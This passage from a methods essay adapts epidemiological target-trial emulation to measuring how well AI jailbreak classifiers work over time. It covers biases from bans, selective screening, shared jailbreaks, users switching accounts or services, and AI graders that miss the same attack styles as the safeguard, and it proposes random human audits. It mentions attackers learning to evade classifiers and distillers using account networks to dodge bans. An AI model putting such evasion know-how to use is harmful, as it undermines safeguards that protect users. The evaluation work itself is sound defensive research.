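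Some policies are also impossible to tell apart at time zero. A provider may want to know whether to ban accounts after three flagged conversations or after five, but an account with no flags fits both rules on the first day. Hernán and colleagues suggest copying each individual into every arm that fits and censoring a copy once the records no longer match its rule. After an account's third flag, its copy in the five-flag arm is censored if the provider bans the account, and its copy in the three-flag arm is censored if the account stays active. Any success before the third flag counts in both arms, so it doesn't favor either rule. The remaining copies then need weights, as in any trial with artificial censoring.

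### Accounts screened before follow-up starts

Providers may also start keeping usable records only after a classifier has been running for some time. Suppose a classifier starts screening 1,000 accounts in January, 100 of which belong to persistent attackers. By March, the provider has banned 80 of those 100 based on the classifier's flags, and attackers have learned to get around it completely. The provider then starts grading conversations and compares the 920 remaining screened accounts with 1,000 unscreened ones, 100 of which also belong to persistent attackers. Persistent attackers have a 30% risk of success in both groups, and nobody else succeeds. The risk is 6 ÷ 920 = 0.65% in the screened group and 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3% in the unscreened group, so the classifier appears 78% effective even though it no longer blocks anything.

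Medical researchers call this prevalent-user bias. In *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) explain that this bias made hormone therapy look safer for the heart than it was in the early observational studies, because women susceptible to its harms were less likely to be among the current users.

The bias could also run in the opposite direction. If screening mainly drives away casual users while skilled ones stay, the remaining screened accounts will be riskier than the unscreened ones.

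Nested trials avoid the problem by admitting to the screened arm only accounts that get the classifier that Monday. If the classifier is older than the usable logs, there may be few such accounts or none. Hernán and colleagues suggest instead a trial in which current users of a treatment either stop or continue. A provider could compare accounts it exempts from the classifier with similar accounts that keep it, but it would have to exempt more than its most trusted customers. Such a trial estimates the effect of removing the classifier now, which may be closer to what a provider wants to know about an ageing safeguard.

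Running both kinds of trial also helps detect confounding, and Hernán and Robins recommend this check. If switching the classifier on and switching it off both appear to lower the risk, at least one of the comparisons is biased.

### Counting only accounts that attempt a jailbreak

Most accounts never attempt a jailbreak, but leaving them out can bias the comparison, because a noticeable safeguard can deter users from trying. Kireyev's finding that refusals often make another message less likely suggests that some users give up. Accounts that attempt a jailbreak despite the safeguard are then a more determined group than those that attempt one without it.

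Suppose each arm has 1,000 accounts. In the unscreened arm, 60 casual users attempt a jailbreak and 20% succeed, while 40 determined users attempt one and 50% succeed, for a total of 32 successes. In the screened arm, the classifier deters 50 of the casual users but has no effect on anyone who still tries, so there are 10 × 20% + 40 × 50% = 22 successes.

| | Unscreened | Screened | Effectiveness |
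|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) | 31% |
| Only accounts that attempted | 32 of 100 (32%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | −38% |

The classifier prevents almost a third of successes, but it appears to do harm when the analysis includes only accounts that attempted a jailbreak. Hansford and colleagues describe the same mistake in a study of knee replacements that included only patients who still provided data 12 months after surgery. The comparison is biased if the type of operation affects who provides data and something like persistent pain affects both who provides data and how well they recover.

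Nested trials solve this selection problem by keeping every eligible account in the denominator. Analysts can still study known attackers if they select accounts by attempts made before time zero, because the classifier could not yet have influenced those attempts. The chance that a single attempt gets past the classifier is a separate quantity, which controlled tests measure better than comparisons of accounts do.

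### How often medical studies make these errors

Such errors are common in medicine. *Characteristics of non-randomised studies of drug treatments* (Yaacoub, Porcher and colleagues, 2024) examined 200 studies published in the summer of 2022 and found possible bias from misaligned time points in 70% of them. The most frequent problem was immortal time (42%), followed by eligibility criteria applied after treatment (32%) and the inclusion of prevalent users (24%).

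*Risk of bias in observational studies using routinely collected data* gives a lower figure, with 25 of 77 studies raising concerns. In 19 of these the time points were misaligned, and in 6 the reports did not make clear when follow-up started. Labelling a study as new-user does not guarantee alignment. *New-user and prevalent-user designs and the definition of study time origin* looked at 36 studies that said they included only new users of a treatment, and just 53% reported that eligibility, treatment and follow-up all started together in both arms.

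The errors can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Hansford and colleagues cite an observational study in which long-term statin users had 77% lower odds of lung cancer than non-users. Dickerman and colleagues used nested trials to compare people starting statins with people who did not, and found no effect on cancer, as randomised trials have. Their hazard ratio was 1.02, where 1 means that events occur at the same rate in both groups. In a study of colon cancer, classifying patients by how much chemotherapy they ended up receiving gave a hazard ratio of 3.33 for the shorter course, suggesting that it greatly worsened survival. Copying patients into both arms and censoring them gave 0.96, the same as the randomised trial.

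An analysis that corrects for immortal time can still be biased by who gets treated and when. Kuehne, Arvandi and colleagues (2022), in *Causal analyses with target trial emulation for real-world evidence*, analysed records of ovarian cancer patients in eight ways to estimate how second-line chemotherapy affected survival. A randomised trial had found a hazard ratio for death of 1.01 for early compared with delayed treatment. Comparing patients who ever had the treatment with those who never did, with simple adjustments for their condition at the start, gave 0.51, as if treatment halved the death rate. When the researchers counted the time before treatment as untreated, to correct for immortal time, the estimate rose to 1.41. A likely reason is that doctors treated patients whose disease was getting worse. Only the full emulation, with weights, came close to the trial, at 1.12. If a provider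 screens accounts when they start to look suspicious, correcting only for immortal time could likewise change its estimate from one that makes the classifier look too effective to one that makes it look harmful.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations with the randomised trials they imitated. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58, rising to 0.83 among the 62 pairs where the emulation matched the trial's design more closely. This is encouraging, but 93% of the pairs concerned drugs, and the review excluded policy and behavioural interventions, which are in some ways more like AI safeguards.

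Providers can also test their analysis for immortal time. *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection* describes IMMORTOOL, a tool that simulates a treatment with no effect and calculates how beneficial it would look if the analysis ignored immortal time. A provider could give invented screening dates to accounts that never had the classifier and run its usual analysis on them. An estimate far from zero would indicate a mistake in the design.

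### Bans that remove persistent attackers

Even in a correctly aligned trial, the mix of accounts changes over time. Suppose each arm starts with 200 persistent attackers and 800 ordinary accounts, and the provider bans every account that succeeds. Persistent attackers have a 20% chance of success per week without the classifier and 5% with it. For ordinary accounts, the figures are 0.4% and 0.1%. The classifier therefore reduces each active account's weekly chance of success by 75%.

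| | Persistent attackers left, unscreened | Persistent attackers left, screened | Effectiveness in that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of week 1 | 200 | 200 | 75% |
| Start of week 12 | 17 | 114 | 14% |
| Start of week 15 | 9 | 98 | −2% |

Most of the persistent attackers in the unscreened arm succeed early and are banned, but many in the screened arm keep their accounts because the classifier stops them from succeeding. By week 15, so many more attackers remain in the screened arm that its success rate is higher than the unscreened arm's. The classifier therefore seems to have lost all its effect, although it works exactly as well as it did on the first day.

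Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles. Lipsitch, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Depletion-of-susceptibles bias in influenza vaccine waning studies*, warn that it can make a vaccine seem to wane when it does not, even in a randomised trial. It may also explain some negative estimates of effectiveness. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* describes a study that found negative relative effectiveness six months after a booster dose. The researchers attributed this to an effect of earlier immunity, but a critic argued that the group without the booster may have run out of susceptible people.

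Cumulative risks are less misleading because they keep counting the accounts that have already succeeded. By week 12 in the example, 22.4% of unscreened accounts and 10.1% of screened accounts have succeeded, so the classifier lowers an account's risk over 12 weeks by 55%. That is less than the 75% in the first week, but the decline is not evidence that the classifier got worse. A persistent attacker who fails one week can try again the next, so the classifier only delays some successes.

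Depletion also complicates the most direct test of whether users learn to get around a safeguard, which is to compare accounts first screened early in the rollout with accounts first screened later, over the same calendar period. Lipsitch and colleagues recommend this design for influenza vaccines. They prove that it doesn't produce false waning if everyone gets vaccinated before the influenza season begins. It can if some people get vaccinated during the season, and a safeguard rollout is always like this because jailbreak attempts happen year-round. In the example, accounts screened since week 1 would still include 98 of their 200 persistent attackers at the start of week 15, compared with 9 among accounts about to be screened for the first time. The first group would have far more successes in week 20, and an analyst could mistakenly attribute the difference to practice.

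Comparing accounts with similar histories of flags and attempts would reduce the bias. In Lipsitch and colleagues' model, the bias disappears if everyone in a group has the same underlying risk and the researchers know who is still at risk. How much the comparison helps therefore depends on how well an account's history reveals its user's persistence. How much depletion matters also varies. *Waning in influenza vaccine effectiveness against influenza A(H1N1)pdm09-associated hospitalization in children* measured depletion directly and concluded that it probably had minimal impact on the study's estimates. Depletion might have a similarly small impact on a safeguard study if even persistent attackers rarely succeeded.

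Bans also change who enters later trials. DeMonte and colleagues point out that people at high risk of COVID-19 may catch it before a later trial starts and no longer be eligible, which could make a vaccine look more effective in earlier trials. Bans could instead make an AI safeguard look more effective in later trials. Suppose a classifier prevents 40% of successes by persistent attackers, whose 12-week risk without it is 50%, and 90% of successes by casual users, whose risk is 2%. A trial with 100 persistent and 900 casual users in each arm would find an effectiveness of 53%. If bans had reduced the number of persistent attackers to 10 in each arm by the time of a later trial, that trial would find 79%, even though the classifier was no more effective against either group.

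Nested trials make this shift visible but do not remove it. Standardisation, which recalculates each trial's result for one fixed mix of accounts, can remove it to the extent that the logs show which accounts belong to persistent attackers. DeMonte and colleagues note that standardisation adjusts only for observed characteristics. A banned attacker who returns with a new account, for example, looks like an ordinary new user. If a later trial has no persistent attackers, it also has no data from which to estimate their results.

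### Successes that nobody reviews

Reviewers cannot read millions of conversations, so a provider may have them check only those that a classifier flags. If that classifier is also the safeguard being tested, the measured outcome depends on the safeguard. Suppose each arm has 10,000 accounts, with 100 successful jailbreaks in the unscreened arm and 50 in the screened arm, so the true effectiveness is 50%. In the unscreened arm, the classifier records flags without blocking anything. It flags 50 of the 100 successes, and reviewers confirm them. In the screened arm, the classifier blocks the jailbreaks it flags, so the 50 that succeed are the ones it misses, and reviewers never see them. Reviewers therefore count 50 successes in the unscreened arm and none in the screened arm, and the classifier appears 100% effective, as would one that caught only one jailbreak in a hundred.

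Closer attention to screened accounts produces the opposite error. If reviewers find 80% of the 50 successes in the screened arm and 40% of the 100 in the unscreened arm, they count 40 in each, and the classifier appears useless. Hernán and Robins describe this problem for hormone therapy. Doctors who know that a woman takes hormones may look harder for breast cancer, so she is more likely to be diagnosed even if the treatment doesn't affect her risk. Missing the same share of successes in both arms distorts the estimate much less, because the error cancels out of the ratio. If reviewers found 40% in each arm, they would count 20 in the screened arm and 40 in the unscreened arm, and the estimate would still be 50%.

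Aligning time zero does not correct this selection bias, but weighting can if every conversation had a known chance of review. The provider could review all flagged conversations and a random 1% of the rest, then count each success in the random sample 100 times. If each of the 50 missed successes in the example occurred in a separate conversation, a 1% sample would more likely than not contain none of them, and a 10% sample would contain five on average. Reviewing a larger share of the conversations that another detector finds suspicious would catch more for the same effort, as long as the rest also had some chance of review. If reviewers see only what the classifier flags, they cannot tell from the log how many successes it missed.

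### Missing logs

Some conversations are missing from the logs, for example because a customer opted out of storage. If the customer opted out before time zero, its accounts are not eligible, and the estimate applies only to the remaining accounts. This doesn't bias the comparison, but the safeguard could perform very differently for the excluded accounts.

Opting out after time zero is more serious, especially if screening prompts it. Hernán and Robins advise against excluding people whose records stop partway through a study. Researchers should instead count them up to that point and then treat them as lost to follow-up. Weights can correct for this loss if leaving is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics. DeMonte and colleagues make the same assumption about people who drop out of their vaccine study.

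Suppose each arm has 1,000 accounts, and 40 of the unscreened ones succeed. In the screened arm, customers with a total of 100 accounts opt out as soon as the classifier arrives, and 18 of the other 900 accounts succeed. The remaining logs are the same however many of the 100 missing accounts succeed. If the missing accounts are like the rest, about two of them succeed, and effectiveness is 50%. If none succeed, it is 55%. But a customer might have opted out because its users were doing something it did not want the provider to see. If 22 of the missing accounts succeed, effectiveness is zero, and if all of them do, it is −195%.

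## What the method still has to assume about attackers and outcomes

Hernán and colleagues warned that emulating a target trial cannot solve problems with the data, and missing conversations are one such problem. In *"Target Trial Emulation" for Observational Studies*, Hubbard, Gatsonis and colleagues (2024) warn that such studies can still be biased by unrecorded confounders, by assessors who know which treatment a patient received, and by incomplete or inaccurate records. Their example is a study of US veterans that compared two COVID-19 vaccines. It matched the groups on characteristics such as age, sex and race, but a difference in occupation could still have biased the result if some jobs carried a higher risk of infection.

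*Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* objects to the word "emulation" because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. An AI provider can at least hide the arm from its graders. The provider will find it harder to make up for not knowing why an account was screened, how accounts affect each other, or which replies really contained harmful help.

### Confounding by suspicion

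Providers apply stricter screening to accounts they already distrust. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", which make the company's detection models more sensitive. Anthropic may apply these filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies and remove the filters after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI relaxes screening for people it trusts, such as vetted cybersecurity defenders, who get fewer refusals from its classifiers. Both practices put riskier accounts in the screened arm, which makes the safeguard look less effective than it is, or even harmful.

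Doctors create the same problem when they give a drug to their sickest patients, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, tested whether nested trials can overcome it. They used UK health records from 2010 to 2015 to emulate monthly trials of two heart failure drugs and compared the results with those of randomised trials. In this table, a ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with the drug:

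| Drug | Randomised trials | Emulation, unadjusted | Emulation, adjusted in four ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-blockers | 0.69 | 1.13 | 1.03 to 1.18 |
| Digoxin | 0.99 | 2.05 | 1.28 to 2.30 |

Beta-blockers save lives, but none of the analyses found a benefit. Digoxin has no clear effect on mortality, but it appeared to raise mortality by at least 28%. A neural network that used each patient's full medical history did no better than the simpler methods. The researchers also simulated data with a true ratio of 0.61. Their estimates ranged from 0.61 to 0.66 when they adjusted for all five confounders, but two of the methods gave 0.75 and 0.78 when they left out two of the confounders. This suggests that the errors came mainly from the records, which lacked a standard measure of heart failure severity for over 95% of patients.

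An AI provider can record its own screening rule. If only a risk score and chance determine which accounts get the classifier, adjusting for the score removes the confounding at time zero. This works even if the score predicts misuse badly, because accounts with the same score are assigned to one arm or the other only by chance. The provider has to save each score as it stood on the day of the decision, since a score calculated later could reflect what the account did after screening began.

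The advantage is smaller if staff can override the score. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend an individual user's access to its cyber models after human review and warnings. A reviewer might act on a tip from another company, and the logs would not record it. For example, among accounts with the same recorded history, such tips might concern 30% of the screened accounts and 10% of the unscreened ones, and the accounts they concern might have ten times the risk of the others. Even if the classifier had no effect, the screened arm's risk would then be (0.7 + 0.3 × 10) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 10) = 1.95 times the unscreened arm's. A classifier that prevents 75% of successes would appear to prevent only 51%.

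Hubbard and colleagues consider this kind of sensitivity analysis essential. The provider would not know the true percentages, but it could work out how unevenly the tips would have to be distributed to change its conclusion. DeMonte and colleagues used a simpler check in their vaccine study, repeating the analysis eight times and leaving out a different recorded characteristic each time. The results barely changed. This makes it less likely that an unrecorded characteristic of similar importance biased their estimates, but a more important one still could have.

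A strict cut-off instead violates positivity. If every account with a risk score above 80 gets the classifier and no other account does, the two arms have no scores in common. Accounts just above and just below 80 should still be similar, so the provider could compare those, although the result might not hold for the most suspicious accounts. The provider would learn more by also applying the classifier to a random half of the accounts with scores between 60 and 80. No account would lose the classifier as a result.

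Comparing two versions of a classifier may also reduce confounding. Hubbard and colleagues note that comparing two similar vaccines is probably much less vulnerable to confounding than comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people. If a provider moves some of its distrusted accounts to a new classifier and leaves others on the old one, both arms contain distrusted accounts. But this comparison estimates only how much better the new classifier is than the old one, which may by then prevent very little.

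### Outcomes the safeguard cannot affect

Hubbard and colleagues also recommend checking for bias with negative control outcomes, such as financial fraud for a classifier that screens for requests about biological weapons.

Suppose that, after all adjustments, screened accounts have 1.2 times the risk of a successful weapons jailbreak that unscreened accounts have, and twice the risk of a successful fraud jailbreak. Given the higher fraud risk, the screened accounts were probably riskier from the start, so the classifier may not be doing harm even though the weapons ratio is above 1. If the confounding were equally strong for both outcomes, the corrected ratio would be 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6, which is an effectiveness of 40%. But the confounding may well differ between outcomes. If a provider screens accounts because they asked about pathogens, it selects users more for their interest in weapons than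 for their interest in fraud. The confounding would then be stronger for weapons, and the true effectiveness would be above 40%.

Fraud fails as a control if the safeguard affects it indirectly. When the weapons classifier's flags lead to bans, the banned accounts can no longer attempt fraud. Fraud then falls in the screened arm, which can hide that the accounts in that arm were riskier to begin with. The same happens if refusals drive users away.

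The provider could avoid this by running the classifier silently for the first two weeks after selecting an account, recording its scores without blocking anything or otherwise acting on them. The classifier could not affect any outcome during that time, so a difference between selected and unselected accounts would come from how the provider selected them or from chance. Fan and colleagues used digoxin, which a randomised trial had already found not to affect mortality, for a similar purpose. However, accounts the provider distrusts would go two more weeks without protection. The difference may also fade after those two weeks if the provider tends to select accounts just after a burst of suspicious activity.

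These choices let a provider pick the analysis that makes its safeguard look best. Hubbard and colleagues point out that researchers usually do not register observational studies in advance, and that results can vary dramatically with the data source and the analysis. They recommend fixing the protocol and analysis plan before analysing any data. For a safeguard study, the plan should also name the control outcomes.

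### Jailbreaks that spread between accounts

Attackers who share jailbreaks violate the usual assumption that screening one account does not affect another's risk. Statisticians call this problem interference. Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding*, explain that researchers must then specify which two treatment patterns to compare, such as treating everyone and treating no one.

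For example, suppose that 8% of accounts would jailbreak the model if none had the classifier. The provider then uses it to screen half of all accounts. The risk falls to 2% in the screened accounts and to 6% in the unscreened ones, because attackers find fewer jailbreaks to share. A nested trial compares 2% with 6% and estimates an effectiveness of 67%. But compared with having no classifier, the risk has fallen by 75% in screened accounts and by 25% in unscreened ones. The trial underestimates the benefit because the classifier also protects the comparison group, much as vaccination can protect unvaccinated people by reducing the spread of a disease.

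Sharing can also make the estimate too high. While half of the accounts are unscreened, attackers with access to one have little reason to work on defeating the classifier. Once every account is screened, they all have a reason, and a single method posted online can help all of them. If the risk with everyone screened turned out to be 4%, the classifier would cut the original 8% risk by only half, compared with the 67% estimated during the rollout.

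Paschalidis and colleagues propose a way to estimate effects despite both interference and hidden confounders, and they apply it to vaccination rates and COVID-19 deaths in US counties. Their method would be hard to apply to safeguards. The analyst has to know in advance who can influence whom, but people share jailbreaks in forums and private chats that the provider cannot see. The method assumes that treatment does not respond to earlier outcomes, whereas providers often screen accounts because of what those accounts did. It also assumes that the treatment effect is the same for everyone at all times, which rules out the decay that a safeguard study is supposed to detect.

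Providers can still trace some of the sharing from the text of the prompts. If nearly identical jailbreaks appear in several accounts, the dates indicate which account used the jailbreak first. Providers could then estimate roughly how much sharing matters by separating copied successes from original ones. This estimate would miss jailbreaks that users had reworded, and an apparent original may have come from a forum.

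### Users who move to other accounts or services

Blocked users can also take their requests elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes AI labs that got around the company's restrictions to train their own models on Claude's answers. They bought access from resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts, and one network had more than 20,000. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Distillation differs from jailbreaking, and most people who attempt a jailbreak presumably have far fewer accounts, but the example shows that banning one account may do little to stop a determined user.

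The effect on the estimate depends on where blocked users go. Suppose each of two arms has 1,000 accounts, and 20 in each would succeed without the classifier. The classifier stops 10 of the 20 in the screened arm.

| What the 10 blocked users do | Successes, screened | Successes, unscreened | Successes elsewhere | Estimated effectiveness | Successes really prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50% | 10 |
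| Succeed through other accounts in the unscreened arm | 10 | 30 | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| Succeed through new accounts or another service | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |

In the second row, the classifier prevents nothing but appears more effective than when it works. The blocked users raise the risk in the unscreened arm, so the comparison counts each of them twice in the classifier's favour. In the third row, the estimate is correct for the accounts in the trial but misses what their users did afterwards. A new account cannot join a trial that has already started, and if it succeeds before the next Monday, it cannot join any later trial either.

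Many of the malicious users that providers catch seem to move between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly found such users working with several AI models. One was an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned to ChatGPT and used it to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. A provider's logs don't cover its competitors' services, so an estimate from those logs can only measure misuse of that provider's own service.

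A provider can look for displacement within its service by checking whether successes in unscreened accounts rise just after it screens a large or risky batch of other accounts. If it links accounts that seem to belong to one person, it can switch the classifier on for all of them at once.

### Screening whole organisations or regions

Applying the same idea to whole organisations would keep more of the sharing and switching within one arm, because colleagues who exchange prompts would either all have the classifier or all lack it. Some enforcement already applies to whole organisations. For example, OpenAI may suspend an entire organisation's access to its cyber models if the organisation has not provided an identifier for each of its users.

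DeMonte and colleagues suggest that future methods could use people's locations to account for interference between them. Location is probably less useful for jailbreaks than for infections, because a forum post can reach every region at once. Users can also disguise where they are. For example, the labs that Anthropic describes used resellers because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Location might be more useful for attacks that circulate mostly in one language.

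Comparing organisations also brings back the problem of missing logs. OpenAI applies extra blocking of individual requests to organisations whose data it does not retain, so anyone studying that blocking would be unable to grade those organisations' conversations afterwards.

A provider could also measure the spillover directly by screening a random 20% of accounts in some organisations and a random 80% in others. If unscreened accounts have fewer successes in the organisations where 80% of accounts are screened, the classifier probably protects them indirectly. If they have more, blocked users are probably switching to unscreened accounts. The two effects could cancel out, so finding no difference would not rule out either.

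### Graders with the safeguard's blind spots

Nested trials also assume that researchers measure the outcome correctly. DeMonte and colleagues considered this plausible because their data came from official health and surveillance databases. A safeguard study would probably have to use another AI model to grade most outcomes. In an exploratory analysis of medical studies, Wang and colleagues found that emulations with lower-quality outcome data tended to agree less with the randomised trials they imitated.

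The grader may miss the same jailbreaks as the safeguard, especially if the provider trained both on the same examples. Suppose two arms of equal size would each have 100 successful jailbreaks without the classifier, 60 in a known style and 40 in a new one. The classifier stops every jailbreak in the known style and none in the new one. The grader detects all the successes in the known style but only a quarter of those in the new one.

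| | Unscreened | Screened | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 60 + 40 = 100 | 0 + 40 = 40 | 60% |
| Successes the grader finds | 60 + 10 = 70 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 86% |

The grader finds 70% of the successes in the unscreened arm but only 25% in the screened arm, because the classifier has left only the style that the grader is bad at recognising. Hiding the arm from the grader does not close this gap, because the grader already treats each style the same way in both arms.

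The same error can hide much of a safeguard's decay. If the new style later accounts for 80 of the 100 successes, true effectiveness falls from 60% to 20%. The grader would count 40 successes in the unscreened arm and 20 in the screened arm, so estimated effectiveness would fall only from 86% to 50%. If the grader never detected the new style, estimated effectiveness would be 100% in both periods.

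Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a standard correction for an imperfect AI grader. It uses the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of real successes it recognises, and its specificity, which is the share of failures it recognises:

true rate = (graded rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

People estimate the two error rates by hand-grading a sample. In the example, specificity is 100%, so using one sensitivity for both arms divides 70 and 10 by the same number and leaves effectiveness at 86%. The correction works only with a separate sensitivity for each arm, which gives 70 ÷ 0.7 = 100 and 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40.

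Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, found the same problem when ranking AI agents by task completion rate. In simulations with four agents, applying a single correction to all of them left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. They also cite an earlier analysis in which three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest records of agents' work but only 18% to 48% in the longest. If screened users need longer conversations to get harmful help, this could also cause a grader to miss more of their successes.

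Correcting separately for each kind of conversation is possible but needs many human grades. When Ameur and colleagues divided tasks into 48 types, even 4,800 human grades provided enough examples for only about 80% of the cases. A provider would have no human grades for a style of jailbreak that had just appeared.

Graders also make the opposite error, rating responses as harmful when they are not. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses to harmful requests. An AI judge had rated all of these responses as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases (22%). The paper also tested four other judges, whose accuracy varied with the attack and the model and was on average only slightly better than chance. The study used small or medium-sized open models and older judges, so newer graders may do better. Because people checked only responses that the first judge had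 rated as harmful, the study could not measure how many successful attacks that judge missed.

False alarms usually push estimated effectiveness towards zero, because they add similar numbers to both arms. If each arm has 10,000 accounts, with 100 real successes in the comparison arm and 40 in the safeguard arm, a grader that wrongly marks 1% of the other accounts as successes would count 199 and 140, and effectiveness would appear to be 30% instead of 60%. Retries can make this worse. If the grader misjudges one harmless reply in 1,000, a user who receives five replies has a 0.5% chance of a false success, while one who keeps trying and receives 50 has a 4.9% chance. A safeguard that makes people try more often could therefore seem to increase misuse.

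### Random human audits

A weighted random sample, the remedy for conversations that nobody reviews, also works for grading errors. Since the outcome is an account's first success, the simplest approach is to sample whole accounts and read all their conversations. In the example with two styles, the grader missed 30 successful accounts in each arm. If reviewers check a random tenth of the accounts in which the grader found nothing, they will find three of those 30 in each arm on average. Counting each of the three ten times gives 70 + 30 = 100 successes in the unscreened arm and 10 + 30 = 40 in the screened arm, so effectiveness is again 60%.

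Ameur and colleagues use a more general version that corrects false alarms as well. Applied to accounts, it gives each one the value

g + (a ÷ p) × (y − g)

Here *g* is the AI grader's verdict (1 for a success and 0 otherwise) and *y* is the reviewer's. The audit includes each account with probability *p*, and *a* is 1 if the account is included and 0 otherwise. Accounts outside the audit keep the grader's verdict, and each correction to an audited account has weight 1/*p*. The average of these values estimates the share of accounts with a success. This estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the grader is, as long as the provider chose *p* itself and the reviewers are right. In the simulations with four agents, this approach kept the largest bias below 0.3 percentage points.

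Using several AI graders does not replace the human audit, since they may all fail on the same cases. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulated this by making every grader fail on the same cases, about 8% of the total. Estimates based on random human audits remained valid. Better graders reduce the number of human grades needed, but the validity of the result still depends on the audit.

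A small audit can still give a very imprecise estimate. Reviewers in the example might by chance find one missed success in the unscreened arm and five in the screened arm, which would put effectiveness at 25%. If those counts were reversed, the estimate would be 83%. The provider can improve precision by auditing more of the accounts that the grader classifies with low certainty. Under the rule that Ameur and colleagues derive, an account with a 50% chance of being a success should be about five times as likely to be audited as one with a 1% chance. They also set a minimum audit probability for every account, which is especially important for shared blind spots because the grader may assign those conversations a very low probability of harm.

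Checking the results every week can also make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues that updated the results after every task, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value throughout in only 54% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% but were wider. They also assume that the true success rate stays constant, and it would change when a new attack wave begins. A provider that wants to detect decay therefore needs enough audited accounts in each wave, because an audit from March cannot correct the grader's errors on an attack style that first appears in June.

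Human reviewers also make mistakes, so, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, an AI grader's measured error rates describe how well it agrees with people rather than how often it is right. If the reviewers in the example recognised only half of the new-style successes, the corrected totals would be 85 and 25, and effectiveness would appear to be 71% instead of 60%. Reviewers also need a clear definition of success. The reviewers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. To count only replies that would help an attacker, a provider would need reviewers who know the subject well enough to identify them.

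## What a pooled estimate averages across attack waves

Human audits take time and successful jailbreaks are presumably rare, so a single weekly trial may contain only a handful of confirmed successes. Analysts usually respond by pooling, or computing one effect from all the emulated trials. Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but if a safeguard's effectiveness changes between attack waves, the pooled estimate is an average that may be far from the current effectiveness.

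### The case for pooling

Suppose each weekly trial has 1,000 accounts per arm, with 20 successes in the unscreened arm and 5 in the screened arm. Estimated effectiveness is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 91%. Pooling twelve independent trials with the same results would narrow the interval to between 67% and 81%. Nested trials share accounts, so pooling them would improve precision less, but the improvement could still be large.

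Medical researchers face the same shortage. *A Statistical Framework for Understanding Causal Effects that Vary by Treatment Initiation* (Benz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) uses 84 monthly trials, from January 2005 to December 2011, to study weight loss after bariatric surgery. Only 1–2% of eligible people have this surgery each year. In 24 of the 84 trials, fewer than 100 patients had surgery, and in 12 of those, fewer than 25 did. Benz and colleagues note that the low power of single trials was one of the main reasons researchers developed sequential trials.

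The usual way to pool is to fit one logistic regression to the rows of every trial. For the classifier, a simple version would be:

log odds of a first success in week k of trial j = a(k) + b(j) + c × screened

Here a(k) lets the risk change during follow-up, b(j) lets it differ between trials, and c is the effect of the classifier. Su and colleagues describe models of this kind, with the trial number as a covariate. The term b(j) adjusts for months when more active attackers raise the risk in both arms. Because c is the same for every j, the model assumes that the classifier works equally well in every month.

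Pooling therefore relies on trial effect homogeneity, the assumption that effectiveness follows the same curve in every emulated trial. An analyst can let c change with k, so that protection fades as users gain experience, and still pool the trials if it fades the same way in all of them.

When the treatment effect is constant, pooling is valid and precise. Gervasoni and colleagues simulated two trials under this condition 1,000 times, with 1,000 people each time. A pooled linear regression was unbiased, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 96% of runs. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.029, compared with 0.036 to 0.068 for methods that do not assume a constant effect. The most precise of those methods would need about 50% more people to match the pooled regression's precision.

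Benz and colleagues consider a common effect plausible for many drugs, because a pill doesn't change from year to year. Most drug studies therefore adjust for calendar time as a source of bias and don't treat it as something that might change the effect. A classifier's effect can change much faster, because attackers look for ways around it. Pooling the weekly trials within one attack wave therefore seems much safer than pooling across waves. An analyst can check whether the estimates differ between trials before pooling them, but may miss a real change when successes are few.

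### Three waves and one number

Here is an invented example with one trial per attack wave. The number of eligible accounts falls as the rollout proceeds.

| Wave | Eligible accounts | Risk if unscreened | Risk if screened | Effectiveness | Reduction in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2% | 0.2% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 2% | 0.8% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 4% | 3.6% | 10% | 0.4 |

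There would be 200 + 120 + 80 = 400 successes if none of these accounts had the classifier, and 20 + 48 + 72 = 140 if all of them did. Effectiveness pooled by eligible accounts is therefore 1 − 140/400 = 65%.

The 65% estimate is correct for the whole period but greatly overstates the classifier's current protection. A provider that applied it to wave 3 would expect the classifier to prevent 52 of the 80 successes, when it would prevent 8.

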